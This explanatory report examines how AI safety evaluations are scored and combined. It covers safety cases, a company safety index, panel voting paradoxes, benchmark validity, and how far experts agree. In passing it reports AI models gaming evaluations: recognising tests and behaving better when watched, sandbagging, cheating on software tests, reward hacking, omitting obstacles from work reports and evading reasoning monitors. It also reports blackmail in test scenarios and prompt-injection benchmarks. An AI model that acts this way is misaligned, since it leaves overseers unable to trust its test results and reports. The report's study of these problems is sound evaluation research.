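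Jüni and colleagues also looked at individual features of the trials. When the people assessing the outcomes knew which drug a patient had received, trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by an average of 35% (plausible range 1% to 57%). The total scores were not significantly related to the size of the benefit. Jüni and colleagues recommended assessing the important features one by one.

Medicine largely followed this advice, but it still structures assessors' judgement. In 2019 Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, introduced RoB 2, its current tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials. Assessors answer set questions in five domains, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and whether outcome data are missing. An algorithm proposes a rating for each domain, which the assessors can change. A trial has a low overall risk of bias only if it is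 low in all five domains, and a high rating in any one domain makes the overall rating high. This is close to the minimum rule for combining safety scores, and it prevents good record-keeping from compensating for a botched randomisation.

A careful structure does not guarantee that experts will agree. Silvia Minozzi and colleagues (2020) had four raters apply RoB 2 to 70 trials. Their agreement on the overall rating was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect. The raters were trained and answered the same questions about published papers, which is probably easier than judging a new AI model.

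### Safety cases

Ratings record what experts think of each factor, but not why a given set of ratings is good enough. A safety case is meant to supply that reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Safety cases are already common in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil.

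Safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on one or more of three arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the capability (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions (alignment). As models become more capable, inability arguments no longer hold, and developers have to rely on the other two.

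Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model would not significantly help novices make a biological weapon. An inability argument for this might need five supporting claims:

- The developer has identified the steps at which novices usually fail.
- The model, with its refusals switched off, does not get novices past those steps.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.
- The novices in the tests resemble the people who might attempt an attack.
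- Nobody will be able to improve the model much after release.

Test results support the second claim directly, but the other four need different evidence. A reader can challenge any of these claims without disputing the whole verdict. If a critic shows, for example, that the testers gave the model no access to search tools, the third claim fails and so does the argument.

To assess confidence in a case, reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false even though its evidence is sound. The developer must answer each defeater, or record it as a remaining doubt and justify accepting it. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues applied this method to an inability argument about cyber attacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, but trying to do so improved the argument.

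The arithmetic still shows how quickly doubts build up. If a conclusion needs all of its *n* supporting claims, and the chance that claim *i* is false is *d*ᵢ, the chance that they are all true lies between

1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) and 1 − max(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ).

If each of the five claims above has a 5% chance of being false, this range runs from 75% to 95%. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five claims are true is about 77%. Averaging the five confidence levels would give 95%, which is right only if the claims would all fail together. The range also doesn't account for the possibility that the argument needs a sixth claim nobody thought of.

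A safety case can also become a defence of a decision that its writers have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people working on it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The mediating assessments protocol is meant to prevent this by having people assess the parts before anyone discusses the conclusion. AI developers could combine the two methods by asking separate teams to rate the evidence for each claim and another team to look for defeaters.

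### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent example of experts turning a large amount of AI safety evidence into a single mark. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the index's summer 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

The institute's staff first collected evidence on each indicator from public documents and from a survey of the companies. Each expert then gave every company one letter grade in each domain that the expert had been asked to cover. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, and could add written reasons. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, and averaged the experts' grades to get a domain score. The average of the six domain scores is the company's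 overall score. The table gives the results for four of the companies:

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C− | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | D+ | D− |
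| **Overall** | **37** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **F (0.33)** |

This is almost the reverse of the mediating assessments protocol. The experts weigh the indicators holistically within each domain, and a formula produces the overall mark. No expert gives an overall verdict on a company, so nobody can say that a combination of weaknesses in different domains is worse than the average suggests.

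The formula also has implicit weights, because each domain counts for a sixth of the total. If the experts weighted indicators equally within domains, each of the four on existential safety would count for 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing for 1.7%. Good grades can offset bad ones. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling far more capable systems. If the overall grade were a company's worst domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

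Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. The nine overall grades in the results table all fit a rule that rounds down, so Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The table marks OpenAI's C as a fall from the previous edition, but that fall means little because it depends on 0.02 points, and the report's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much the experts disagreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Not every expert graded every domain, either. Existential safety has the lowest grades of the six domains, which may be because the companies performed worse there or because its graders were stricter.

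The index rates companies, not models. Only four of its 37 indicators are benchmark results, and they would determine about 7% of the overall score if indicators were weighted equally within each domain. The evidence on dangerous capabilities is mainly about whether a company tests for them properly. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet listed which biology and hacking tests each company had run, who had designed them and whether the company had published its methods, but mostly omitted the models' scores. A company that tests thoroughly and finds that its model is dangerous could therefore get a better grade than one that tests a harmless model badly. This makes sense for judging conduct, but it means that Anthropic's C+ is not a rating of any particular Claude model.

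Disclosure has a large effect on the grades. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not answer it, hold the bottom four places. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify.

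A stricter method is available for at least one of the domains. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria with fixed weights. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. The index borrows SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, but leaves the weights to the experts. Its B− for Anthropic looks far more generous than 34%, though the two scales differ and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The detailed scores still involve judgement, but an outsider who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

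### When a panel contradicts itself

Averaging grades hides disagreement, but voting can cause a stranger problem. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its safeguards are sound and its alignment is acceptable. Three experts judge both conditions:

| | Are the safeguards sound? | Is the alignment acceptable? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
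| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel's judgements are inconsistent even though each expert's are consistent. The panel accepts each condition by two votes to one and has agreed that the conditions together are sufficient for release, yet it opposes release by two votes to one.

Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this flaw extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give each expert the same influence, and decide every question by the same rule, using only the opinions about that question. No such procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers when the questions include two conditions and whether both hold.

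The panel must therefore either vote on each condition and let the verdict follow, which releases the model against the majority's view, or vote only on the release, which holds the model back without a majority for any particular reason. Voting only on the release is always at least as cautious, because any majority that accepts both conditions is also a majority for each one.

The difference can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose each expert is right about each condition 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often the panel would release the model:

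| The truth | Vote on each condition | Vote on the release |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| It meets only one | 9% | 7% |
| It meets neither | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the conditions leads to the release of more acceptable models, but also more unacceptable ones. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a mistaken release is than a mistaken delay. If the risk is catastrophic, avoiding mistaken releases may well justify the extra delays.

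The problem persists with numerical ratings if the panel uses a minimum rule, which takes the lower of two scores as the overall score. Suppose three experts rate a model's safeguards and alignment at 80 and 80, 80 and 20, and 20 and 80. If the panel averages the ratings for each factor first, both averages are 60, so the overall score is 60. If each expert first takes the lower of their own two ratings, the results are 80, 20 and 20, which average 40. With a cut-off of 50, the model passes under the first method and fails under the second.

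The mediating assessments protocol is exposed to this because the panel settles a group rating for each factor before it votes. The panel could rate both factors satisfactory and then vote against release, and the verdict would be hard to explain in the written reasons. The panel should decide beforehand which vote counts, and record each member's judgements as well as the majority's. In the example, that record would show that two of the three experts had each found a different serious fault, and the developer could investigate both before asking the panel to vote again.

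## Whether the separate scores measure safety

Experts, formulas and structured panels all start from test results, so all of them can go wrong if the tests measure something other than safety. Formulas are the most vulnerable to this problem because they give a misleading score the same weight as a sound one. Someone could accept the case for formulas in principle and still reject one for AI models because they distrust the scores it would use.

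### What makes a test valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. Psychologists call that quality a construct because nobody can observe it directly. A tester sees a model refuse 940 out of 1,000 harmful requests and infers how well the model resists misuse.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a way to check whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Its scores should agree with those from other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and differ from those from tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Suppose a developer gives 20 models two tests of resistance to prompt injection and one exam in general knowledge. If the two injection tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.2 with the exam, they probably both measure something other than general knowledge. If all three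 correlate at 0.8, the injection tests may measure little beyond what the exam measures. If the injection tests correlate at only 0.1 with each other, a model's score on one is a poor guide to how well it would resist other injections.

Low agreement can also come from noise. A test's reliability is how well its scores correlate with those from a repeat of the same test. The highest expected correlation between two tests is √(*r*₁ · *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their reliabilities. If both are 0.7, two tests that measure exactly the same quality would correlate at only about 0.7.

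A score's validity also depends on its use. The share of crude requests that a model refuses may be a good guide to how it will respond to careless members of the public but a bad one to how well it will withstand a determined attacker.

### Safety scores that track capability

Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues raised the problem of discriminant validity for AI safety in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on capability benchmarks into one score and correlated these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Results on many of the safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

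A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because a model that understands requests better may also be better at recognising harmful ones. But such a test adds little information to a formula that already includes capability. If the formula counts capability against a model and also rewards a safety score that mostly reflects capability, the two indicators partly cancel out.

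Benchmarks outside safety have the same problem. *Measuring what matters* (Andrew Bean, Ryan Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found weaknesses in construct validity throughout. Many benchmark makers had not clearly defined the quality they wanted to measure, and only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models.

### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

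In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and three other independent researchers tested whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks, using each benchmark's official code, on up to 22 models that nine developers had released in 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What counts as a good result | Models with usable scores |
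|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Labels 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe | Correct labels | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose output contains an attacker's instructions, in 300 cases | Not following those instructions | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Receives 44 harmful tasks with several steps | Completing as little of them as possible | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Does office work while attackers inject instructions, in 100 cases | Resisting the attack and doing the work | 5 |

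One of the faults they found is in a scoring formula. R-Judge's headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the total. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its score would be

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

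Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, called 96% of the harmless records unsafe. OpenAI's o3-mini called only 3% of them unsafe, but missed nearly half of the unsafe records. The published figures give both models an F1 of about 0.70, although Llama is almost useless as a monitor and o3-mini is merely too lenient. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on the harmless and the unsafe records, is 0.52 for Llama and 0.76 for o3-mini, compared with 0.5 for always answering "unsafe".

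The choice of formula also changes how closely R-Judge tracks general knowledge. Wang and colleagues gave the models two exams, MMLU and the harder, science-based GPQA. They report rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, for the 20 models with all the necessary scores:

| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
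| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Specificity (share of harmless records that the model labels safe) | +0.16 | +0.07 |

All three rows come from the same answers by the same models. R-Judge looks like a test of capability when scored by F1, but looks nearly independent of capability when scored by specificity. Specificity is no better as a safety score, though, because a model that called everything safe would get a perfect score.

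### Different tests, different rankings

Wang and colleagues had scores for the same 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Five of these models show how much the ranking can change from one benchmark to another. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means safer.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
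| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranks first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge specificity and second to last on InjecAgent. It may rank first on AgentHarm partly because it is less capable, since the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A more capable model that was just as likely to attempt harmful tasks would look less safe. The score is reasonable for judging how much harm the model can do today, but it is a poor measure of propensity.

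The rank correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm across the 18 models is +0.02. In the published scores, the correlation is about +0.4 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, and about −0.2 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. A developer that swapped one benchmark for another would often choose a different model.

As Wang and colleagues stress, these low correlations do not show that any of the benchmarks is invalid. Spotting danger in a record, ignoring an injected instruction and refusing a harmful task are different things, so there is no reason to expect scores on them to correlate. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test resistance to injected instructions, so their scores should correlate, but only five models had AgentDojo scores, too few to tell whether they do.

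The audit also shows that correlations based on a few models can mislead. Across the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but it disappeared with 18 models. It would have been easy to explain the apparent trade-off, for example by supposing that training models to refuse harmful tasks makes them more likely to judge harmless ones unsafe. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Two unrelated tests would give about the same result, since the standard error of their rank correlation is 1/√(*n* − 1), or 0.41 for seven models.

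Even 18 models is a small sample. The correlation ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out, so a modest relation in either direction is still possible. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was similarly unstable, at 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20. Developers often compare a new model with only a handful of others, and a pattern among so few models is weak evidence.

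### Whether the scores predict anything else

Another way to check a test is to see whether it predicts behaviour outside the test. Wang and colleagues used three outside measures: succeeding at ordinary customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing forbidden requests written as jailbreaks. They removed the part of each ranking that general knowledge could predict, and correlated what was left. The top row of the table shows the plain correlation with general knowledge, and the other rows show correlations adjusted for it.

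| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the +0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test stands out. This is evidence of convergent validity, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about safety in general, since AgentHarm scores predicted little about blackmail and leaks. The plausible range is also wide, from +0.17 to +0.97 when Wang and colleagues allow for similarities between models from the same developer.

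The more knowledgeable models behaved worse in the blackmail scenarios, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found on many safety benchmarks. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini did so in 1%. However, when Wang and colleagues extended this part of the audit to 40 models, the correlation with knowledge weakened from −0.44 to −0.16. How safety scores relate to capability therefore depends on the test, the formula and which models are in the sample.

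Wang and colleagues list several other limits. They ran each model only once per benchmark, so they do not know how much the scores would vary between runs. They planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and call all the analyses exploratory. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, not skill with tools or planning, so adjusting for them may not remove all the influence of capability from the safety scores. The comparisons with task success could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, and smaller ones may well exist. None of the outside measures estimates harm in real use.

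They also tested only whether one score can replace another and did not test combinations, so a supporter of an index could still argue for combining these benchmarks.

### One model, several hazards

The models in the audit are old by the standards of late 2026. A newer source is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched in December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Its topics include chemical and biological risks, prompt injection, cybersecurity, data protection and bias. It also measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how testers score a task instead of doing the task.

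The gaps between models are large. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures for two of the hazards, and in both columns lower is better:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate | Successful prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
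| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% |

The figures show wide differences between models on each hazard, but they cannot show whether any model keeps its rank from one hazard to the other, because no model has a figure in both columns. Google has the worst result on one hazard and the best on the other, but these results come from different models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, and the contrast could come from size, training or age. The figures therefore don't support Fakti.bg's reading of them as a sign that a model's performance varies with the type of test.

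Gray Swan allows others to reuse its results, so a developer could run the right comparison by taking only the models scored on both hazards, ranking them on each, and correlating the ranks. A correlation near 0, like the one between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, would mean that scores on one hazard could not substitute for scores on the other.

Safeguards against misuse may be more consistent. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted universal jailbreaks in all five risk domains tested. This makes sense if a developer's filters and refusal training work similarly whatever the subject of the request. The result is not evidence about whether the same two models cheat on their tasks.

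### From test scores to the laboratory

A test that accurately measures a model's knowledge can still be a poor measure of its danger. Models do very well on written biology questions, but a novice using one still has to keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with models did, compared with 6.6% of the group without.

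That is four people out of 77 against five out of 76, so the models clearly did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

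The trial suggests that a rule based on written biology scores would have overstated how much these models helped novices. It doesn't show how large the gap between scores and actual help is for newer models, which may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph or planning weeks of work. Researchers would have to measure the relationship between scores and danger again after each substantial advance, and a trial like this takes months.

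### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is most damaging for tests of propensity.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, misbehaves at a rate *m* when it does not recognise one, and never misbehaves when it does. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is then

(1 − *a*) · *m*.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, recognises 80% of tests, and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If its successor recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves in 20% of the rest, they will measure 1%. The measured rate has halved, but the successor misbehaves twice as often in real use, where there is no test to recognise. A formula that gives a better score for a low measured rate would favour the less safe model, and adding more tests of the same kind would not help.

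Anthropic has some experimental evidence that this happens. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model, released in September 2025, remarked on being tested or otherwise called out its evaluators in about 13% of cases. Researchers also found patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent a situation as fake or suspicious. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminded the model of its principles, without any wish to deceive, but the measured rate of misbehaviour would still be too low.

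The problem has continued with newer models. The newsletter thezvi relays several findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A similar score from a model that recognises more tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour. How much weaker depends on *a*, which is hard for anyone to measure accurately because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

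Capability scores can be inaccurate too. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also cheat to get a score it has not earned. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR considered none of these values reliable.

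METR found the obviousness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that testers would also notice worse behaviour. It also said that it might become more worried if future models behaved much better in tests, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A lower cheating rate would then count against a model's safety, and equal-weights formulas fail when a score's relation to safety reverses in this way. To handle the reversal, a formula would have to specify the cheating rate at which it happens.

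More realistic tests would reduce the problem. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the company's Sol model. Such tasks should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary work, but OpenAI still says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show.

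### Repairing the benchmarks

Benchmark makers could adopt many changes besides better realism. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and made ten recommendations, mostly borrowed from safety engineering and measurement theory.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested for known problems with known triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 looked for new versions of problems that researchers already expected, and only two looked for unforeseen behaviour. Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to state which risks it excludes, but only 34% did. They also recommend open-ended methods, such as programs that keep rewriting prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards, or tests in which many agents interact, as agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

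In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass rate, which counts a rude joke and instructions for making a nerve agent as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues suggest severity scales like those doctors use for injuries and security specialists use for software flaws. They also recommend that benchmark makers report uncertainty. Because the test prompts are not a random sample of what users will ask, they recommend calling a result an observed frequency instead of a probability.

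The remaining recommendations concern how scores relate to the real world. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. They want benchmark makers to first define what they intend to measure, then choose proxies based on how people use the model and calibrate scores in a way others can trace. Comparing test results with records of real use would be especially valuable against evaluation awareness. If a model cheats on 1% of tests but monitors catch it cheating on 5% of similar real tasks, the test result is misleadingly low, whatever the reason.

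These changes would improve the inputs to a formula, but some make a single number harder to produce, because they leave the benchmark maker with a range instead of one value, several levels of severity and a list of exclusions. Open-ended tests also change from one model to the next, which makes comparisons less fair. Developers could keep a fixed set of tests for comparing models and use the open-ended ones to find new dangers.

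### Experts and invalid tests

Invalid tests mislead experts as well. A panel that sees only the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini would think the two models were equally good at spotting unsafe actions. Asking ten experts instead of one would not help, because they would all make the same error, and averaging removes only errors that differ between people. Their agreement could also make the panel more confident in the wrong conclusion. Red-teamers who work with the model directly are partly protected from a bad benchmark, but the model may also recognise that they are testing it.

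Experts can check how a score came about if they have access to the answers and a reason to be suspicious. Anyone who saw that Llama 3.1 8B had labelled nearly every record unsafe would discount its F1. Evaluation awareness is much harder to deal with in this way. OpenAI's own tests found little progress in biology between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the newer model recognised some of the tests as tests and held back. The tests may instead have measured different skills, and an expert who has only the scores cannot tell which explanation is correct.

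## How reliable experts are when they judge AI models

Experts can all agree and be wrong, and they can be right most of the time without knowing when to doubt themselves. Agreement, accuracy and self-knowledge therefore need separate evidence. For people who assess AI models, there is a little evidence on each, mostly from tasks much narrower than deciding whether to release a model.

### How closely experts agree

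Some of the best direct evidence on agreement concerns chemical and biological safety. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models. In one test, an automated attacker spent five rounds trying to persuade a model to give hazardous help. In another, the model answered open-ended technical questions whose answers could be used to cause harm. An AI judge scored the results. Three experts in chemical and biological safety then scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers, without knowing which model had produced each one or how the AI judge had scored it.

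| Average score out of 100 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the model resisted (higher is safer) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 51.2 | 0.91 |
| How harmful the answer was (higher is more dangerous) | 46.1 | 43.7 | 36.3 | 0.85 |

The agreement figure is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than between the scorers. Both figures are high. The experts also sorted the material into three verdicts, and their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.7, far higher than the 0.16 that trained raters reached when they judged medical trials with RoB 2.

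The third expert still scored the models' resistance about 11 points lower than the other two. Agreement could be high despite this gap because the conversations differed from one another much more than the experts did. If all 50 conversations had come from one model and its developer had required an average score of 60, two experts would have passed the model and the third would have failed it.

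Jin and colleagues call the third expert stricter, which fits the low scores in the first row of the table. In the second row, however, a low score means an answer was less dangerous, so this expert's low scores made the models' answers look safer. This expert also scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale for harmful answers. The gap between this expert and the others may therefore reflect how this expert uses the scale more than any view about danger.

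Such a habit does little damage if the same people rate every model and the developer only compares models with each other. It matters when the developer uses a fixed cut-off or changes the panel between releases. A developer could correct for it by having each new panel first score the same set of old conversations.

The experts in this study had a fairly easy task. They scored one conversation or answer at a time on set components, such as how much hazardous content the model revealed. None of them had to weigh a model's knowledge against its safeguards and say whether the company should release it, a holistic judgement on which experts would have the most room to differ.

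### Four assessments of one model

The case of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is closer to a real release decision. OpenAI and three outside groups assessed what the model could do in biology, and their conclusions look contradictory. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one of the outside assessments, and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the other two.

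| Assessor | Task for the model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's own tests for its biological thresholds | Little progress since GPT-6 Astra |
| SecureBio | Answering hard laboratory questions, rebuilding published biological AI tools, and getting past the screening of DNA orders | Some results better and some worse, with no step change |
| Sequitur Research | Running several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work without help | Large improvements |
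| Two leading experts in pandemic science | Suggesting new biological threats in response to brief, open-ended prompts | Weak |

Most of the apparent contradiction between the four conclusions comes from differences in the tasks. Sequitur's task required the model to design an experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. A model could get much better at this without knowing more virology or having more original ideas, so all four conclusions could be true.

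The pandemic experts' verdict of "weak" describes the model's level, not whether it improved on its predecessor. OpenAI had also told them to keep their prompts minimal, to imitate an attacker who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for ideas. A skilled user who pushed harder might have drawn more useful answers from the model. Outsiders cannot check because OpenAI kept the findings secret, with good reason.

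Even one assessor's results can support different conclusions, depending on which tests are considered. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, and did modestly better on a test about human pathogens. But it did worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge, and its score for getting past DNA screening fell from 72.8% to 69.8%. "No step change" is a fair reading of these results, but an assessor who had run only the first two tests would have reported steady progress, and one who had run only the others a decline.

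Assessors can also disagree because they tested different versions of a model. SecureBio first received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's outer biology filters switched off. This version refused only 2.1% of requests to help get past DNA screening, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Two equally good experts who tested different versions would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model itself refuses such requests.

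The 2.1% figure needed interpretation. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this can reduce the direct risk, but pointed out that the same help could work for a harmful sequence. Another expert might have looked at the same evidence and given the model more credit, and neither the table above nor the refusal rate would show that disagreement.

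OpenAI could have found out how far the outside assessors truly disagree by asking SecureBio and Sequitur to rate each other's logs, but there was little time. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November.

It is also unclear what would have changed if the assessors had differed. OpenAI has no threshold for a concerning result on Sequitur's test. OpenAI's system card lists the tests behind its High and Critical levels under a separate heading from "additional informational assessments", and the outside biology results seem to belong to the latter.

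### Whether experts are right

Accuracy is harder to study than agreement because it requires a correct answer. Old forecasts can be checked against what happened. In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about the future of AI and other risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their forecasts with events. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

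| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
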